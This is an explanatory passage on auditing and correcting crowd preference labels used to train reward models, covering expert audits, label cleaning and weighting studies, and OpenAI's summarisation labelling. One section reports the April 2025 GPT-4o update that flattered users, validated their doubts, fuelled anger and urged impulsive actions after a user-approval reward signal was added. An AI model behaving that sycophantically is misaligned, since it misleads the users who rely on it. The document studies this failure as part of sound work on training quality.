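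People still seem less likely than a second AI model to share an AI model's errors. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two AI models from different companies, but only 0.41 between an AI model's errors and those of a group of unaided people. Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or one of the models would have been right on 78.0% of the questions, compared with 65.3% for that model alone.

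That benefit is harder to get in practice. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. On average, even the best rule for choosing between the human and AI answers did slightly worse than the better of the two alone. Jain and colleagues had more success with fact-checking, where people checked only the sentences on which the AI had low confidence. Accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people could also see search results.

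For a spot-audit, a critic is probably more useful than another AI vote. If a critic points out that ibuprofen can weaken some blood pressure tablets, a pharmacist who missed the interaction can look it up and change the label for a good reason. The pharmacist should still record a verdict before reading the critique, so the developer can tell which errors the pharmacist found without help.

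## How audit findings change data and guidelines

Reversing the 26 labels that the pharmacist overruled in the sample of 200 would leave about 1,270 wrong ones among the 9,800 that nobody reviewed, and would hardly change what the model learns. If the crowd chose a reassuring answer about a drug over an accurate one in 300 comparisons, and the audit included six of them, reversing those six would leave 294 labels favouring the reassuring answer and six favouring the accurate one. Each corrected label would have to count 49 times just to balance the others, and what the model learned about the whole topic would then rest on six judgments by one person. The six corrections are more useful as evidence of what went wrong.

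### Choosing a remedy

| Diagnosis | Response | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A few raters gave most of the wrong labels | Retrain or dismiss them, and relabel their work | The remaining raters may share other mistakes |
| The wrong labels show no pattern | Collect more labels per comparison | A shared mistake may be too rare for the audit to find |
| Most raters overlook or misread a rule | Rewrite the guidelines with worked examples, and relabel the affected category | Older labels keep the mistake until someone relabels them |
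| The guidelines don't settle the question | Choose a rule, and mark the old labels as following a different one | The chosen rule may not suit users |
| Raters go by appearance because checking takes too long | Change the task, for example by allowing more time or asking raters to verify a claim before choosing | Raters can't verify every claim |
| Raters lack the necessary knowledge | Send the category to experts | The experts may share mistakes |
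| Both responses are bad | Remove the pair, or have someone write a good response | Similar pairs remain among the unaudited labels |

An auditor can't tell from a wrong ibuprofen label whether the rater ignored a rule, ran out of time or had never heard of the interaction. Raters' own explanations are unreliable, as in Wu's experiment, so a small trial is a better test. The developer could give the same 50 comparisons to three groups of raters, one with extra time, one told to look up every medical claim, and one with unchanged instructions. If the first two groups do no better than the third, the developer probably needs experts.

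Expert labelling is affordable when the category is small. At the prices assumed earlier, $9 for an expert review and $1.50 for a crowd label, expert labels on 1,000 drug-interaction comparisons would cost $9,000 instead of $1,500. It may be harder to recognise which prompts belong in the category. For example, a user might ask why they feel dizzy and mention two medicines in passing, without explicitly asking about a drug interaction.

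Removing the whole category is quicker but leaves the reward model with no labels on drug interactions. The model will then score those answers using patterns learned from other topics, which may include scoring reassuring answers higher. When the problem is a surface feature such as length or flattery, the developer can also add new comparisons. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) proposes generating contrasting examples that penalise the biased preference.

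### OpenAI's summarisation project

The best-documented example of a developer acting on expert checks is still an OpenAI project from 2020, which trained models to summarise Reddit posts. It followed the 2019 project in which raters had rewarded copied sentences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports that the researchers kept in much closer contact with the labellers this time. They defined a good summary as one they themselves judged to be good, and hired labellers because they couldn't make tens of thousands of comparisons on their own.

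Researchers at OpenAI began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few labellers to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and drafted instructions for a larger group. New labellers received paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

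The task made it harder for labellers to skim. They first read the summaries without the original post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the post might miss. They then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale that recorded their confidence in their choice.

Most comparisons went to a single labeller, but 10% to 20% of each labeller's work came from a shared pool. The researchers used this pool to measure agreement and could show labellers where they differed from others. The researchers also occasionally judged comparisons themselves to see how often each labeller agreed with them. They answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements over video. They paid by the hour, so labellers earned nothing extra by rushing. They dismissed the lowest performers.

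OpenAI also collected labels in large batches and retrained its models between batches, whereas in 2019 the model had trained on labels as they arrived. To check whether labelling drifted over time, OpenAI included comparisons between an early model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. The share of labellers who preferred the early model's summaries stayed roughly constant. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the check used new summaries rather than repeating identical pairs, and a steady overall share could hide changes that cancelled out.

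The agreement rates leave out comparisons where either judge was indifferent, so two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time.

| Judges compared | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A labeller and a researcher | Two summaries from the same early model | 77% ± 2 |
| Two researchers | Two summaries from the same early model | 73% ± 4 |
| A labeller and a researcher | Training data as a whole (estimated) | 73% ± 3 |
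| Two labellers | Training data as a whole | 72% |
| The majority of three labellers and a researcher | Training comparisons with enough shared labels | 77% |
| Two researchers | The hardest type | About 65% |
| Two researchers | The easiest type | About 80% |
| Two researchers | Comparisons they had discussed | About 95% |

Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. The calculation that revealed a 14-point shortfall in the 2019 data gives an expected agreement of 72.5% here, almost exactly the 73% estimated for the training data. This is only a rough check because the inputs come from slightly different sets of comparisons. There is no sign of a habit that the labellers shared and the researchers didn't, though this method would not detect a habit common to both groups.

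One check found that the labellers had been right. On news articles, they strongly preferred the first three sentences to the published summaries. This resembled the preference for copying that had caused problems in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues examined 143 of these judgments and concentrated on the 20 in which the labeller had favoured the opening sentences by three points or more on a seven-point scale. Thirteen of the 20 published summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The news sites had written them as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. The fault was in the summaries, so retraining the labellers would have been a mistake.

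### Why removing doubtful labels did not help

OpenAI measured each labeller's confidence and agreement with the researchers, then tried removing the labels that looked least reliable. This generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others, but still better to keep than to drop. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

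Stiennon and colleagues don't explain the result, but simple arithmetic makes it less surprising. Suppose a reward model learns about some feature of a summary by counting votes for and against it, and that the researchers' choices are right. If most labels match the researchers 73% of the time, adding a small group of weaker labels improves the estimate as long as they match more than about 63.5% of the time. The lowest agreement rate that Stiennon and colleagues report is about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, so even those labels were probably worth keeping.

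Low confidence may also have reflected close comparisons rather than careless work. A model needs examples of close comparisons to learn fine distinctions, and a wrong label does less harm when the two summaries are nearly equal in quality. Some labellers may have had low agreement rates because they received harder comparisons. OpenAI had already dismissed its weakest labellers, so few very bad labels may have been left to remove.

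These explanations all concern random error. If the labellers had shared a mistake, they would probably have been confident about it, and neither the filters nor a test on their held-out labels would have exposed it.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 automated cleaning methods on four datasets and found that removing suspect pairs worked better than reversing their labels. In the most successful method, six existing reward models scored each pair, and a label became suspect if more than half of them scored the rejected response higher. Yeh and Li then trained a language model on the cleaned data and used another reward model to score its answers.

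| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the suspect pairs improved the score on all four datasets, but reversing their labels made it worse on three. When Yeh and Li read 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2, they found that many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Reversing the label doesn't fix such a pair. Some of the suspect labels were also correct, so reversing them introduced new errors.

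The method looks for pairs on which several models contradict the label, whereas OpenAI's filters looked for hesitant labels and labellers with low agreement, which may be why the results differ. Yeh and Li also scored the final answers with a reward model, which may favour the same kinds of answers as the six used to select pairs for removal. Removing pairs can also lower the score, which fell from 6.32 to 3.27 on PKU-SafeRLHF when only the pairs on which all six models contradicted the label were removed. It is therefore sensible for a developer with audit results to reverse a label only when an expert has judged that pair.

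### Training on many crowd labels and a few expert ones

A developer can also keep every crowd label and let a trusted set determine how much each one counts. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, did this with 155,577 votes from Arena. Their reward model minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the usual loss on vote $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. All weights start at 1. After each stretch of training, the method calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected the model's loss on the trusted set, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. A vote's weight can fall to zero but not below.

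In the main test, the trusted set contained 6,796 comparisons on science, mathematics and coding. Some labels came from annotators with a relevant degree or experience in software, and others from checks of whether a mathematical solution was correct. On another 6,796 comparisons from the same sources, weighting reduced the loss from 0.663 to 0.557. This means the typical probability that the model gave to the better response rose from 51.5% to 57.3%. The unweighted model was barely better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693.

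Some of the improvement probably came from giving more weight to votes on technical subjects rather than from discounting wrong votes. Driss and colleagues present the method's ability to pick out relevant examples as one of its strengths, but it also means that an auditor can't use the gain to measure how much crowd error the method removed.

The researchers also tested whether trusted labels are more useful as training data or as a guide to the weights. With a base of about 33,000 crowd votes, holding back 250 trusted pairs to set the weights and training on the rest worked better than training on all of them, at every size tested from about 1,700 trusted pairs to 6,796. A developer with 200 expert labels has far fewer than the smallest of these sets. Reusing a small trusted set is also risky. In some runs with a different trusted set, the weights fit it too closely, and performance on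 new comparisons got worse.

Weighting can't correct a mistake that every crowd worker makes. If all the crowd labels on a drug interaction are wrong, the method can reduce their weight to zero, but the model still won't have an example of the right answer. The developer also has to add some expert labels to the training data.

How strongly to apply the experts' corrections depends on how many there are. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, studied this for labels made by an AI model, with a few human labels as the trusted set. At each training step, their method compares the direction in which the two kinds of label would push the model on the same items. The difference is an estimate of the cheap labels' bias. Applying the whole correction removes the bias on average, but makes training noisy when there are few trusted labels. With unlimited cheap labels, the best share of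 the correction to apply is

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the bias, $n$ the number of trusted labels, and $S$ the variation in the trusted labels' effect that the cheap labels can't predict. If the best share is a half with 100 trusted labels, it is 90% with 900. Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier methods of this kind when human labels were scarce. The same reasoning should apply to crowd labels with an expert sample, but they didn't test that.

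Min and colleagues tried to correct the labeller instead of the labels. Their expert, Alice, and their non-expert, Bob, were simulated. Each judged a response by a weighted sum of the scores real people had given it for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice gave correctness a weight of 1.04 and verbosity a small negative weight. One of the five versions of Bob gave correctness a similar weight but verbosity almost three times that weight.

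The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels for 8,218 pairs. They then estimated how each label affected the model's performance on 432 pairs that Alice had labelled, and split Bob's labels into a more helpful half and a more harmful half. A standard classifier found the weights that best separated the two halves, and these became Bob's new weights.

Bob's labels initially matched Alice's about 73% of the time. With the new weights, agreement rose by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%. Both gains came from using all of Alice's labels, though Min and colleagues report that about 50 were enough to update Bob's weights accurately.

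The experiment is encouraging for a developer who can afford only a few expert labels, but real raters would be harder to correct. Bob adopted his new weights at once and applied them perfectly. He also saw the same correctness score as Alice for every response, so he could value accuracy too little but never mistake a false statement for a true one. Giving accuracy more weight would not help a rater who believes the ibuprofen answer.

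### How feedback can fail

Raters who get feedback from an auditor may learn to predict the auditor's choices. OpenAI showed labellers the researchers' choices and kept the people who agreed with them, so some of the 77% agreement resulted from this feedback and selection. That was reasonable in a project that defined quality by the researchers' judgment, but it is riskier when the labels are supposed to reflect medical facts. If raters notice that the pharmacist tends to choose the response with more warnings, they may start doing the same even when some of the warnings are false, and their agreement with the pharmacist will go up. The developer can test for this by planting pairs in which the more cautious response is wrong, or by comparing the raters' choices with those of a second expert whose feedback they have never seen.

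New guidelines can also spread an expert's own bias. A pharmacist who overvalues caution affects 200 labels in an audit, but may affect all of the next 10,000 after rewriting the guidelines. If the same pharmacist does the next audit, the results will appear to improve. OpenAI's summarization instructions, for example, ranked capturing the essence of a post above being concise. The trained models tended to write near the upper length limit, because labellers favoured longer summaries. After controlling for length, the preference for the larger model's summaries over human-written ones fell by about five points, to roughly 65%. Favouring coverage may have been the right choice, but the researchers who made it were unlikely to question it in their own checks.

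Old labels keep influencing the reward model after the guidelines improve, unless the developer removes them or gives them less weight. OpenAI trained each of its reward models on every label it had collected so far. About a sixth of the last model's labels came from the first batch, which was collected before the quality checks became stricter. Suppose that 300 old labels all wrongly favour the reassuring drug answer, and that under new guidelines the crowd gets 80% of another 300 comparisons right. The combined labels still favour the wrong answer by 360 to 240. The developer should therefore record which version of the guidelines each label followed, so that it can find the labels that need another look when the guidelines change.

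### Deciding on the response in advance

An audit changes nothing if the developer explains away its findings. The clearest example comes from a model release rather than a set of preference labels. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

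The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

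OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. By the Sunday after the launch, it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The next day it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The favourable user data were weak evidence that the testers were wrong. People tend to like being agreed with, so a more sycophantic model would probably do well in a trial that measured what users liked. User approval had also helped train the update, so the trial shared a bias with the training data. A developer would make the same mistake by rejecting a pharmacist's audit because new crowd raters also preferred the long ibuprofen answer.

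This is easier to recognise before the results arrive and a launch depends on them. The developer could decide in advance to keep health labels out of training if the pharmacist overrules a unanimous crowd on more than 10% of the audited comparisons. In the earlier example with three crowd labels per comparison, the figure was about 5% without shared mistakes in the crowd and 14% with them. The rule should also specify who may make an exception and require a written reason from that person.

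A vague concern is harder to turn into a rule. If any tester's unease could stop a launch, nothing might ever launch. A more practical rule might require a test before release for any problem that two testers report independently. This rule might not have caught the sycophancy, since concerns about tone and style could have led to a test of the wrong thing, but it would have forced someone to investigate. OpenAI has since promised to block launches on qualitative signals even when user trials look good, though its account doesn't specify how strong a signal has to be.

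### Testing a change on a fresh sample

To find out whether the changed guidelines reduce raters' mistakes on comparisons they haven't seen, the developer needs to audit a new random sample of labels made after the change. The sample must be large enough to detect the improvement the developer hopes for. Rechecking the original 200 labels wouldn't show whether raters have improved, because the developer has already corrected those labels and raters may have seen them as worked examples.

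A fresh sample also guards against mistaking chance for improvement. When a developer rewrites the guidelines for the topic with the worst audit result, that result was probably due partly to chance, so the topic's error rate would tend to look lower in the next audit even if nothing had changed. The developer can account for this by auditing the topic once more under the old guidelines, or by comparing the old and new guidelines at the same time.

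In the simplest version of that comparison, the developer assigns half of the raters at random to the new guidelines and gives both halves the same new comparisons. The pharmacist judges them without knowing which group gave which label. If the raters get 50 of 100 drug comparisons wrong under the old guidelines and 30 under the new ones, easier prompts can't explain the difference. The result is more convincing if the pharmacist didn't help write the new guidelines.

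The sample should include cases in which the old habit gave the right answer. In the earlier example, before the change, raters missed 30 of the 94 comparisons in which the shorter response was better and six of the 106 in which the longer one was better. Suppose a new guideline warns raters against padding, and in a fresh sample with the same mix they miss 11 of the first kind and 25 of the second. The total is still 36 errors, but the raters are now biased towards shorter responses instead of longer ones.

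Min and colleagues found a trade-off when they reversed suspect labels in data they had deliberately biased towards length. Reversing the most suspect 9.8% of labels raised the reward model's accuracy from 49.9% to 64.1% on pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response. Accuracy fell from 44.9% to 38.1% on pairs in which people had preferred the longer one. A model trained on the data without the added bias scored 58.5% and 41.8% respectively, so the reversals did more than undo the added bias. The gain on the shorter-response pairs is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers had used those same pairs to decide which labels to reverse.

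The developer also has to check the reward model, since much better labels made Bob's reward model only slightly better. After retraining, the pharmacist can judge new pairs of drug answers and see how often the reward model scores the better one higher. If the raters have stopped choosing the reassuring ibuprofen answer but the reward model still scores it higher, old labels in the training data are a likely cause.
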